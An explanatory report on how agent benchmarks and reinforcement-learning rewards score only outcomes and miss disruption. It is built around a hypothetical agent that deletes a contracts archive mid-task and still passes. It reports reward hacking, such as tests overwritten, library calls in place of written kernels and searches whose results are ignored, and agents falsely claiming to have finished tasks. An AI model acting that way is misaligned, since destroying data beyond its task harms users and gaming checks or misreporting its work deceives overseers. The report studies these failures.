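# Why AI task rewards and agent benchmarks score outcomes but not disruption

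## How an AI agent's run becomes a score or a reward

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, to act over many steps. Developers test agents by giving them tasks and checking afterwards whether the required result exists, and they train agents largely on similar checks. A score that depends only on the required result is an outcome score. It is often a simple pass or fail, and its average over many tasks is the success rate. Outcome scores usually leave out what the agent changed, used up or demanded of people along the way. This report calls those effects disruption. A run can cause a lot of disruption and still pass.

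### One task from instruction to score

Suppose an employee asks an agent to add up the March travel invoices in the shared folder, enter the total in the budget workbook and email it to Dana in accounts. The task consists of this instruction and a starting state. Here, the starting state is the employee's email account and a company drive that holds fourteen invoices, the workbook and several hundred files unrelated to travel.

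A run is one attempt at the task, from the instruction to the last action. Researchers also call it a rollout, trajectory or trial. In this run, the agent lists the folder, extracts the amount from each invoice and asks the employee to confirm each amount separately. When it tries to save the workbook, the drive is full. The agent deletes the largest file it can find, an archive of signed supplier contracts, then saves the workbook and sends Dana the correct total.

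A grader turns the finished run into a score. Graders can be programs, models or people; this one is a short script with two checks. It compares one cell of the workbook with the correct figure, and it searches the sent mail for a message to Dana that contains the same figure. Both checks succeed, so the run passes. The script does not look for the contracts archive, count the questions to the employee or add up the computing bill.

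*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which merges the results of 30 agent benchmarks into one corpus, provides a notation for this procedure. Applying check *i* to a run τ produces a result rᵢ = vᵢ(τ), and a scoring rule *f* combines the results into a final score S = f(r₁, …, r_N), which is 0 or 1. Under a direct rule, the result of a single check is the score. An all-pass rule, like the one in the invoice script, gives 1 only if every check succeeds. A threshold rule compares a summary of the results, such as their mean, with a cut-off.

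This chain loses information in two places. The scoring rule generally maps many different patterns of results to the same score, so, as Krsteski and colleagues point out, nobody can recover the individual results from S alone. A run that writes the right total but sends no email scores 0, the same as a run that does nothing. The earlier loss, in the checks, matters more for disruption. Each check takes the whole run as its input, including any deletion, but the person who writes the check decides which parts of the run can affect the result. Anything that no check covers is lost before the scoring rule is applied.

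The term "outcome" can hide this. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, separates the transcript, the complete record of a run, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. This distinction guards against taking the agent's word for its own success. But the missing archive is as much a part of the final state as the workbook cell. In practice, an outcome score depends on a small part of the final state that someone chose beforehand.

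Recording more of what an agent changed does not by itself make a grader penalize disruption. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares graders for investment-banking tasks in which a language model judges each run against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria (median 104). One of the graders, Archipelago, records the differences in the file system between the start and end of the run and gives them to the language model with one criterion at a time. A deleted archive would appear among those differences, but it would lower the score only if a criterion covered it.

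Some task designers do write such criteria. *LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds thousands of office-software tasks whose graders combine positive assertions, about what the agent must write, with negative ones, about what it must leave untouched. The tasks also include decoys, which are records that meet all but one condition of a business rule. If the rule is to pay invoices over 10,000 only after approval, a decoy could be an unapproved invoice over that amount, and an agent that pays it can fail. Negative assertions protect only what they cover, so an agent can still delete a contracts archive that none of them covers without affecting its grade.

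### The three costs

Disruption consists of collateral changes, resource use and user burden. A collateral change is a change that the task did not call for, whether to files, records, systems or other people's affairs. Deleting the contracts archive is an example, but if the employee had asked the agent to clear old archives off the drive, the task might have required the same deletion. Whether a change is collateral therefore depends on the instruction as well as the action.

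Resource use is the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), tool calls, time, money and computing capacity that a run consumes. If the agent reread all fourteen invoices after every confirmation and used ten times as many tokens as a single pass, the figure in the workbook and the score would still be the same.

User burden is the work that a run leaves to people, such as answering questions, approving actions, reading, checking and repairing. It includes the fourteen confirmations and the afternoon that someone spends restoring the contracts from a backup, so one action can cause both a collateral change and a burden. Anthropic notes that tests of conversational agents often use a second language model to play the user. Answering fourteen questions takes no human time when the employee is simulated, so this burden is easy to miss during development.

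Calling these things costs does not establish how much of each was justified. Every run uses some tokens, and asking about an illegible invoice may prevent a wrong payment.

### One grader for comparing agents and for changing them

A benchmark is a set of tasks that developers use to compare agents. People may use its scores to choose one agent over another, but the scoring doesn't change the agent. During training, an algorithm uses rewards to adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A reward is outcome-only when an outcome score is the whole training signal.

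The same grader often produces both the benchmark score and the training reward. According to Dücker and colleagues, the vast majority of agent benchmarks aim to grade each run automatically and on its own, which suits both benchmarking and training. *LegoEnv*'s graders serve unchanged as rewards. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on training a language model, describes software that uses the same code to run and grade the model in both benchmarking and training.

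Cost is probably part of the reason. In a survey published by the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at start-ups and AI laboratories about the market for training environments. Several put the price of one task, including its grader, at $200 to $2,000, and making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision. A laboratory that has paid for a task and its grader has little reason to commission another just for a separate benchmark score. Training is by far the larger use, and an employee of one start-up estimated that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one.

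Barber and Denain list a third use, supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect successful runs and train a model to imitate them. Jiang and colleagues add the runs their graders accept to such a collection. If the two-check script were the filter, the invoice run would be included, and the model would be trained to imitate the deletion along with the rest of the run.

A person reading a benchmark result can also consult the transcript and other records of the run, but an algorithm that receives only the number 1 cannot. For instance, the sample coding evaluation in Anthropic's guide records the number of turns, tool calls and tokens as "tracked metrics", separate from the graders. The guide's sample for a refund task includes a limit of ten turns among its graders, so the number of turns can be either tracked or graded.

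### Reinforcement learning and group-relative credit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives rewards and comes to favour the actions that led to high rewards. Training changes the model's policy, which is its tendency to choose one action over another in each situation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual reward for language models as sparse, meaning that it is zero at every intermediate step, with a single value at the end. That value can come from a model trained on human preferences, another language model acting as judge, or a rule that checks, for example, whether an answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests.

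Training on rules of this last kind is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) defines it as training a model only on whether an automatic check can confirm that its final output is correct. To train the main model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek combined such rewards with others, including one for keeping the reasoning in a single language. It rewarded that model's predecessor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, only for correct answers and a prescribed answer format, and placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning.

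Ignoring the intermediate steps is nearly harmless for a mathematics problem, because a detour in the reasoning uses extra tokens but doesn't affect anyone's files. Much of the earliest work used problems like this, with one question, one answer and no tools. When developers apply the same reward to agents, the intermediate steps become commands on a drive or messages to a colleague, but the reward still depends only on the final result. The method doesn't require this, and *PaperSearchQA* notes that the check may use the whole interaction, including whether a sequence of tool calls satisfies some constraint.

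The algorithm has to decide how much credit a given reward deserves. A pass on an easy task means little, while a pass on a task that the agent usually fails means a lot. An older method, proximal policy optimization, estimates the expected reward with a second model, typically of about the same size as the one in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization: let the model attempt the same task several times and use the average reward of those attempts as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs for each question, *DeepSeek-R1* 16. The credit for each run, or advantage, is

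credit = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Take four runs of the invoice task.

| Run | What the agent did | Reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entered and emailed the correct total; freed space by clearing its own temporary files | 1 | +1 |
| B | Entered and emailed the correct total; freed space by deleting the contracts archive | 1 | +1 |
| C | Included an April invoice and reported the wrong total | 0 | −1 |
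| D | Entered the correct total but never emailed Dana | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Dividing the deviations, +0.5 and −0.5, by the standard deviation gives +1 and −1. This calculation follows *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which divides by the number of runs when computing the variance and adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid division by zero. Dividing by one fewer than the number of runs would give about ±0.87, and some versions skip the division by the standard deviation and keep ±0.5. Runs A and B receive equal credit under all of these conventions.

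In the outcome version of the method, *DeepSeekMath* assigns this credit to every token of the output, which for an agent includes the tokens of its commands. The command that deleted the archive in run B gets +1, as does the step that added up the invoices, and the update pushes the model towards issuing that command again in a similar situation. The careful handling of the drive in runs C and D, where nothing went missing, gets −1. The training objective also caps how strongly one update can respond to a run and penalizes drift away from a reference model, but neither restraint depends on what happened to the drive. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant in which a separate model scores each reasoning step. Step scores could in principle distinguish the deletion from the sum, if someone trained the scoring model to give deletions lower scores.

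A run's credit depends on how its reward differs from the others in its group. If most runs in a group earn the same reward, their credit shrinks towards zero, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains, and the group has less influence on the model. Suppose the agent improves until all four invoice runs pass, but three of them delete the archive. Every run then gets zero credit, so the run that kept the archive gains no advantage over the other three. A single group changes a model only slightly, and this example doesn't show how many thousands of such updates would affect an agent's habits.

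### Misuse and cheating the grader

Two better-known problems resemble disruption but call for different remedies. In misuse, the request is harmful, as when someone asks the agent to destroy a competitor's contracts, and the agent should refuse. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model for *DeepSeek-R1* on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Its general-purpose training then sorted each query into a safety set or a helpfulness set, which determined the reward used. Nothing in the invoice request would mark it as a safety concern, because it is ordinary office work, and an agent that refused it would have failed the task.

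Cheating the grader, which researchers call reward hacking, produces a false pass. *TritonRL* (2025) reports that models being trained to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, passed the unit tests by calling ready-made library functions instead of writing the kernels themselves. In the invoice task, an agent would cheat if it copied the expected total from the grader's files into the workbook without opening an invoice.

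Developers worry a lot about this. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." Run B meets that standard, because the agent worked out the right total from the invoices and Dana has it. Even a grader that no agent could fool would give the run a 1, because the fault lies outside the result that the grader checks.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) calls a constraint outcome-neutral when violating it does not determine whether the agent solves the task. Its two examples are rules for agents that make phone calls: calling only during business hours, and not repeatedly calling someone who does not answer. In the invoice task, leaving unrelated files alone is such a constraint.

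The categories can overlap in a single action. An agent that rewrites a test file so that its broken code passes has both cheated the grader and changed a file it should not have changed. Li and Shi illustrate their method with four runs of a bug-fixing task, in which the same penalty applies to destructive commands and to edits of the test files. A stricter check of the result might catch the edited tests, since the code is still broken, but it would still pass the invoice total.

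## What current benchmarks and training environments check

Many agent benchmarks have public graders, so anyone can count how many resemble the invoice script. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that won awards at academic conferences. Eight of them test code that the agent wrote. Three compare the agent's answer with a reference answer, and another three compare the final state of a database, website or desktop with an expected state. Two measure the quality of something the agent built, such as a model's predictions, and one uses a language model as judge. None of these methods measures how much a run consumed or how much work it left to people. KernelBench, one of the eight coding benchmarks, calls for fast programs, but an agent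 can use a lot of resources to write one.

### Ten graders compared

In the SWE-bench family, each problem comes from a change that developers made to a real software project. The agent receives the code from before the change and a description of the issue, and submits a patch (a set of edits to the code). The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes this procedure for 500 problems from twelve Python projects. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to larger problems, whose reference solutions average 107 lines of code across about four files. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes one bug from each of 200 web applications and replaces the usual tests with a second agent, which opens the patched application in a browser and follows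 written instructions to check whether the bug is gone.

Terminal-Bench covers command-line work such as compiling code and configuring systems. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) says that each of the 89 tasks in the benchmark's second version comes with a container (an isolated software environment) and a test suite. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a technical report with results from an earlier version of the benchmark, states that the agent succeeds only if the system's final state satisfies every assertion.

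*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on desktop work that takes a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim using a tutorial, receipts, bank records and an email that arrives while it is working. The grader compares the final state with a list of checkpoints. Zhu and colleagues' collection of 17 benchmarks includes the original OSWorld, which has much shorter tasks, along with WebArena (tasks on websites), tau-bench (customer service) and GAIA (questions for a general assistant). *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) grades office documents against a weighted rubric.

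| Benchmark | What the grader inspects | Headline score | Disruption that can lower the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Hidden tests on the patched code | Pass or fail | Breakage that the selected tests detect |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Hidden tests on the patched code | Pass or fail | Breakage that the selected tests detect |
| SWEeper-Bench | Two browser tests of the patched application | Pass or fail | Breakage that a test of nearby features detects |
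| Terminal-Bench | Assertions about the container's final state | Pass or fail | Only what an assertion covers |
| tau-bench | The final database and, in some tasks, required text in replies | Pass or fail | Any difference from the expected database |
| WebArena | Answers and selected parts of a website's state | Pass or fail | None |
| OSWorld | Selected parts of the desktop's final state | Pass or fail | None |
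| OSWorld 2.0 | The final state, at about 27 checkpoints per task | Pass or fail, with a partial score beside it | Only what a checkpoint covers |
| GAIA | The final answer | Pass or fail | None |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | The submitted document | Partial | Damage that the rubric names |

Resource use and user burden do not appear in the last column because none of the ten scores subtracts anything for them. Collateral changes do appear, but usually only where someone wrote a check for them beforehand. (AppWorld and SABENCH, two benchmarks outside the table, check for unauthorized changes directly.)

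Zhu and colleagues turned their observations into a checklist for benchmark designers. They recommend that graders comparing states also check parts of the environment irrelevant to the task, such as files that should stay the same. This comes close to checking for collateral changes. Of the three state-comparing benchmarks they assessed, tau-bench met this requirement, but WebArena and OSWorld did not. They warn that agents in OSWorld could take additional harmful actions that the grader never examines.

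### Tests that must still pass

Coding benchmarks detect some breakage because they run two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the agent fixes the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the fix and must still pass after it. An agent that repairs a login page but breaks the password reset can therefore fail, even though the instruction never mentioned password resets. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the second set as a check that unrelated functionality stays intact. For the invoice script, an equivalent test would check that the contracts archive still opens.

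The protection has gaps, partly because SWE-bench runs only some of each project's tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, point out that the grader uses only the test files that the developers modified in their own fix. The researchers ran each project's full set of developer tests on three coding agents' patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified grader. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the agents' success rates by 4.5 percentage points.

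Even a full test suite leaves some behaviour untested. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model write new tests designed to give different results for the agent's patch and the developers' patch. The results differed for 29.6% of the passing patches. Because a different result can still be correct, they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. In 27.3% of the 77, the agent had changed more of the program's behaviour than the developers had, which is the closest thing in the study to a collateral change.

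One example in the study comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. With a setting switched off, SymPy rejected ordinary points with an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch removed the error by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. SymPy then accepted ordinary points, but it also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it is supposed to reject. The patch still passed all the hidden tests. The three agents in the study date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not hold for current models, but a better agent would still be graded on the same narrow choice of test files.

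SWEeper-Bench has its own version of a pass-to-pass test, in which the second agent tries features near the bug. All 15 agents evaluated passed this test in 97.5% to 100% of tasks, and requiring it lowered no agent's success rate by more than 1.5 points. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents rarely break working features. They may be right, but the test is scripted and covers only a few features. The original application with its bug passes about 99% of the time, as it should, so an agent that edits almost nothing will pass too.

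The size of the patches suggests that there was more to examine than the two browser tests covered. When Yao and colleagues told the model GPT-5.6 Luna exactly which bug to fix, instead of asking it to find and fix issues in some area of the application, its median patch shrank from 49 changed lines to 13. Many of the additional lines in the open-ended patches may have been legitimate repairs, but the grader had only those two tests to judge them.

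SWEeper-Bench's grader also applies the agent's code changes to a fresh copy of the application. This makes the result reproducible, but it discards everything else that happened in the agent's working environment. If the agent wiped a table of customer records while testing its repair, the fresh copy would still contain them.

Longer tasks can also make some damage count against an agent's score. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), an agent works through 5 to 15 engineering requests in one codebase, each of which builds on the agent's earlier code. If it breaks a function during the second request, the sixth may fail. Models often passed individual steps, but Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model evaluated, solved whole tasks only 18.5% of the time. Later requests expose damage only if they happen to depend on what the agent broke.

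### Comparing the whole database

In tau-bench, the agent plays a customer-service representative for an airline or a shop, follows a written policy and changes records in a database. After the run, the grader compares the entire database with the one that a correct run would leave. If the agent cancels the right booking but also moves another passenger to a different seat, the databases differ and the run fails. The grader therefore catches wrong database changes that nobody foresaw, without needing a list of things to protect.

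This works because the database is the only part of the environment that can change, and each task has a single correct final version of it. The employee's company drive in the invoice example has more than one acceptable final state, since the agent could create a temporary file or save the workbook under a new name without doing harm. Even in tau-bench, the comparison doesn't measure the burden on the user. An agent could ask a customer to confirm the same booking fourteen times and still leave the correct database. The comparison would also miss a record that the agent deleted and then restored before the end. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* again uses success rate as the main metric for tau2-bench, a later version of the benchmark.

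Zhu and colleagues showed another weakness in the comparison, which is that an agent can pass some tau-bench tasks by doing nothing. These tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to refuse. Refusing leaves the database unchanged, but so does immediately returning an empty response, so both pass. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. The do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

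An agent that does nothing causes no collateral changes, so it always passes a check for them. To fail it, the grader must also require a positive result, such as the customer receiving an explanation of the ticket rules. But if the grader checks for required text with crude matching, it can accept bad replies. In 2% of the airline tasks, the grader looks for text that appears word for word in the database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that outputs the whole database passes these tasks as well as the impossible ones, for a total score of 40%.

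### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues use the idle agent to illustrate one of two ways a benchmark can mislead. A benchmark has task validity when an agent can solve its tasks if and only if it has the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. Tau-bench lacked task validity because the idle agent passed tasks without any information about ticket rules. A benchmark has outcome validity when a positive score means the agent solved the task. SWE-bench Verified falls short on outcome validity because an incorrect patch can pass the tests.

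They assessed ten of the 17 benchmarks in depth. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. In the most extreme case, SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the files containing the tests and score 100% without solving any tasks. Other errors made scores too low. In OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken graders, so a leading agent scored 28 percentage points too low in one section of the benchmark.

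A benchmark can have both kinds of validity and still fail to detect disruption. The invoice agent that deleted the archive was able to do its task and did it, so a benchmark could satisfy nearly every item on the checklist and still pass that run. The exception is the item on irrelevant states, because under it a run succeeds only if files the task didn't require changing are left unchanged.

### Partial credit and negative points

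Giving partial credit is a separate matter from counting disruption. OSWorld 2.0 has both a partial and a binary score, and *RSIAgent* (2026) writes out how to calculate them. If sᵢ is the score on task *i*, between 0 and 1, and N is the number of tasks, then

partial = 100 × (s₁ + … + s_N) ÷ N

binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) ÷ N.

For four tasks with scores of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, the partial score is 60% and the binary score is 25%. In the evaluation published with *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best binary score, 20.6%, but its partial score was 54.8%.

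The paper introduces partial credit so that an agent that completes most of a workflow scores higher than one that achieves nothing. Its checkpoints therefore mostly measure progress towards the required result, which makes the outcome score more detailed. The benchmark also comes with safety reports that audit how agents handled sensitive steps, but these are separate from both scores.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* includes damage in its main score. Its graders first apply about two usability checks per task, and the document must pass all of them. They then add up the weights of about 20 further items. Required components have positive weights, while unintended errors and avoidable damage have negative ones. The graders raise any negative total to zero.

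This floor of zero exists because a designer can list the requirements from the instruction, but "negative failure modes cannot be exhaustively enumerated". A document that earns 12 points for required components and loses 3 for overwriting an unrelated sheet scores 9. A document that earns 4 points and loses 10 scores 0, and it would still score 0 with twice as much damage. Once penalties cancel the points an agent has earned, further damage doesn't lower its score.

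### Resource limits and figures beside the score

Resource use affects most benchmark scores only through limits. Deng and colleagues allowed each model 50 turns per problem. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) kept the processor and memory limits that Terminal-Bench 2.1 sets for each task and added a five-hour timeout. A limit can turn a slow success into a failure, but resource use below the limit doesn't affect the score. With a 50-turn limit, solving a problem in 5 turns counts the same as solving it in 49.

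Researchers often publish consumption next to the score instead. In Yao and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 passed 56.5% of tasks at an average cost of $25.01, while Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 57.5% for $0.76. The cheaper agent was also much slower, at 102 minutes per task against 43, so even a reader who cares only about resources has to decide which one matters. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) lists steps and tokens for OSWorld 2.0 in a table separate from the scores. The larger of its two models scored slightly higher and wrote 135,000 tokens per task, compared with 245,000 for the smaller one. (A larger model usually costs more per token, so this doesn't settle which was cheaper to run.)

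Benchmark developers can also use token counts to advertise how demanding their tasks are. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of 20 very long software tasks, reports an average of 27.2 million tokens per run and a maximum of 877 million as evidence that its tasks are longer than those of other benchmarks.

Measures of user burden are harder to find, even among metrics reported alongside the score. OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated user who can answer questions when a task's files conflict or lack information, and the paper criticizes agents for guessing when they should have asked. Asking can therefore help an agent earn checkpoints, but the scoring doesn't distinguish between asking one necessary question and asking that question plus thirteen others.

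### SWE-bench after OpenAI's audits

In 2026, OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of the two best-known benchmarks with pass-to-pass tests. In February, it published a review of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which means at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. In June 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were invalid.

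The most common flaw was a test that required one particular implementation. In one problem, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, but that name did not appear in the issue description, so correct solutions that used a different name failed. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions, which means the models had seen them in training. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

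OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later the same year. Success rates on the 731 public problems of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automated filter flagged 286 problems. A review by AI agents under human supervision classified 200 of them as broken, and a separate review by software engineers classified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 problems are broken. It now calls for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

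These audits mainly checked whether the tests match the requested feature. The category closest to disruption is low test coverage, which the engineers chose as the main issue in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro problems. But OpenAI uses that category for tests that let an incomplete fix pass, and none of its categories covers tests that fail to detect damage to something else.

Other audits have a similar limitation because they start from failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs from five benchmarks, all marked as failed by the graders, and left the audit of passing runs to future work. Such a sample can show that a grader rejected good work, but not how often a passing agent deleted something along the way. Of the audits discussed here, only the one by Wang and colleagues looked systematically for damage in passing work.

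### What developers disclose about training

Published training methods, such as DeepSeek's for R1-Zero, use outcome rewards, and coding problems with tests are well suited to this kind of training. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that SWE-bench-style problems can be used for reinforcement learning as well as evaluation. If they are used this way, the training grader includes the same pass-to-pass tests, with the same gaps.

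Much less information is public about how commercial agents are trained. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) briefly describes how the company trained codex-1, the model behind the first version of its cloud coding agent Codex. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to make the model run tests repeatedly until they pass, follow instructions precisely, and write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before accepting it.

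According to this description, passing tests was not the only goal. A preference for patches that look like human ones might discourage needless edits, although OpenAI doesn't claim this. The description covers the behaviour OpenAI wanted, but not how it calculated the reward, how much weight it gave style relative to passing tests, or whether it penalised destructive commands.

The document is more specific about honesty. Early versions of Codex often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, so during training OpenAI penalized the model for results inconsistent with its actions and rewarded it for admitting that something was missing. On a set of artificial test cases, the agent correctly said it could not complete the task 85% of the time, up from 15%. OpenAI had noticed a problem and added a reward for something other than the required result.

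OpenAI lists data destruction among the mistakes that Codex could make if it ran on a user's own computer or had network access. As countermeasures, it names a sealed-off container and a view of all changes for the user to review. For the other risks in the list, such as false claims of completion, it also names training. This doesn't prove that codex-1's reward ignored damage, but the protections OpenAI describes rely on keeping the agent away from anything valuable and on having a person check its work, which is itself a burden on the user.

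The addendum dates from May 2025, and OpenAI may train its current models differently. Anyone can read the benchmarks' graders and confirm that they usually score outcomes. Leading laboratories don't publish most of their reward design, so the evidence about training comes from open methods, reusable graders and a few sentences from companies. That evidence suggests that outcome rewards are common, but it doesn't show how often an outcome score is the whole reward or how many developers penalize disruption without saying so.

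## The case for scoring the outcome alone

Developers have published several reasons for grading only the result. A simple check is easy to run and consistent, leaves agents free to find their own methods, and gives them few ways to cheat. Two further arguments are that anyone concerned about a particular kind of disruption can add a test for it, and that permissions can limit the damage once people use the agent for real work.

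### A check that can run millions of times

Reinforcement learning can require millions of scores. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 outputs for each of 32 questions. Each of those roughly 5.3 million outputs needed a reward. A program can compare that many answers with known solutions at little cost, whereas a person spending one minute on each would need more than 40 working years.

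A fixed rule also gives identical runs identical scores, which matters because group relative policy optimization assigns credit by comparing runs. Suppose four runs of the invoice task are equally good, but an inconsistent grader fails one of them. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each passing run gets a credit of about +0.58 and the failed run gets −1.73, so the update discourages behaviour that was as good as the rest. Anthropic lists speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility among the strengths of graders written as code. It describes language-model graders as more expensive and non-deterministic, and human graders as the gold standard but slow.

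DeepSeek also distrusted learned reward models, which are neural networks that estimate how good an output is. It had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training, and retraining the reward models takes computing power and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project's development, records that DeepSeek tried early on to reward individual reasoning steps but gave up because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

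These are good reasons to use programs as graders, but a program can measure some kinds of disruption too. It can count tokens or questions to the employee as easily and consistently as it can check the invoice total. It could also list every file that changed on the company drive. Deciding whether a particular change was justified is harder, and may require the kind of judgement DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

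A consistent check can still be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing scientific results. One problem was that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the errors and gave the agent a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%.

### Methods the designer did not foresee

DeepSeek left R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human ideas about how to reason would hold the model back. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, although it was not rewarded for doing either. In their survey, Yang and colleagues cite an older example, the Go program AlphaGo's "Move 37", which they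 attribute to a reward that did not prescribe how to play.

Anthropic similarly advises that, when testing agents, it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers hadn't considered, and a test that requires certain tool calls in a certain order can reject them. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also warns against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks.

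An experiment in *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) shows how a designer's expectations can mislead. The researchers further trained a model that had learned to zoom in on parts of an image, using questions about spatial relationships and rewarding only correct answers. The share of runs in which it zoomed fell from around 20% early in training to about 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. When they added a bonus for correct runs that used zooming, the model zoomed constantly but gained little accuracy. A grader that required zooming would have penalized runs that reached the right answer without it.

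The same experiment is evidence against the assumption that outcome-only training always makes agents wasteful, since the model stopped zooming, a resource-intensive step, even though it wasn't penalized for doing so. A version that could never zoom reached 58.1%, so early practice with the tool may have helped slightly. DeepSeek's models were less efficient. R1-Zero's outputs grew longer throughout training, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the later R1 model still reasons excessively about simple questions.

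Leaving R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained also made it harder to read, because the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language, which slightly reduced the model's performance. Although DeepSeek is among the best-known advocates of simple rewards, it kept this one because people prefer readable reasoning.

The advice to ignore the path makes sense for an agent's methods, but it doesn't justify ignoring side effects. Requiring the agent to open the invoices in date order would be needlessly rigid. Checking that the contracts archive still exists doesn't restrict how the agent adds up the invoices.

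Neither guide recommends grading the final product alone. Anthropic says it is often useful to grade the transcript as well once tests cover the main results of a coding task. Instead of checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls, Google suggests having a language model judge whether the agent's steps solved the problem "successfully and safely".

A strict outcome check can be as inflexible as a list of required steps, because it can also reject unexpected solutions. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a tau2-bench task and came up with a better result for the customer, but failed the task as written.

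Still, the argument has some force against broad penalties for disruption. An agent might install a small program to read scanned invoices, adding files that no designer had listed. If every unlisted change lowered the score, training would discourage this sensible step as well as deleting the archive.

### Extra reward terms and tool-call hacking

Yang and colleagues warn that each component added to a reward gives the model something else to exploit. They consider sparse rewards harder to hack because they offer fewer opportunities. Research agents, which answer questions by searching the web and other collections, provide an example. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, describe the usual reward for training them as

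reward = λ × format score + (1 − λ) × answer score.

The format score depends on whether the agent writes its reasoning and tool calls in the prescribed form. Its weight, λ, is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.2, a wrong answer earns 0.2 in the correct format and nothing in a broken one. When every run in a group gets the answer wrong, all the credit comes from differences in format. An agent can therefore earn reward for well-formed searches whose results it ignores, which Ma and colleagues call tool-call hacking.

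They trained an existing research agent, DeepResearcher, with this kind of reward and a larger set of tools. Web searches made up 94.6% of its tool calls, and opening and reading pages only 3.2%. In another test, they replaced the text a tool returned with the word "content". DeepResearcher often continued as if it had received real evidence, writing that it had found the information and would now check something else.

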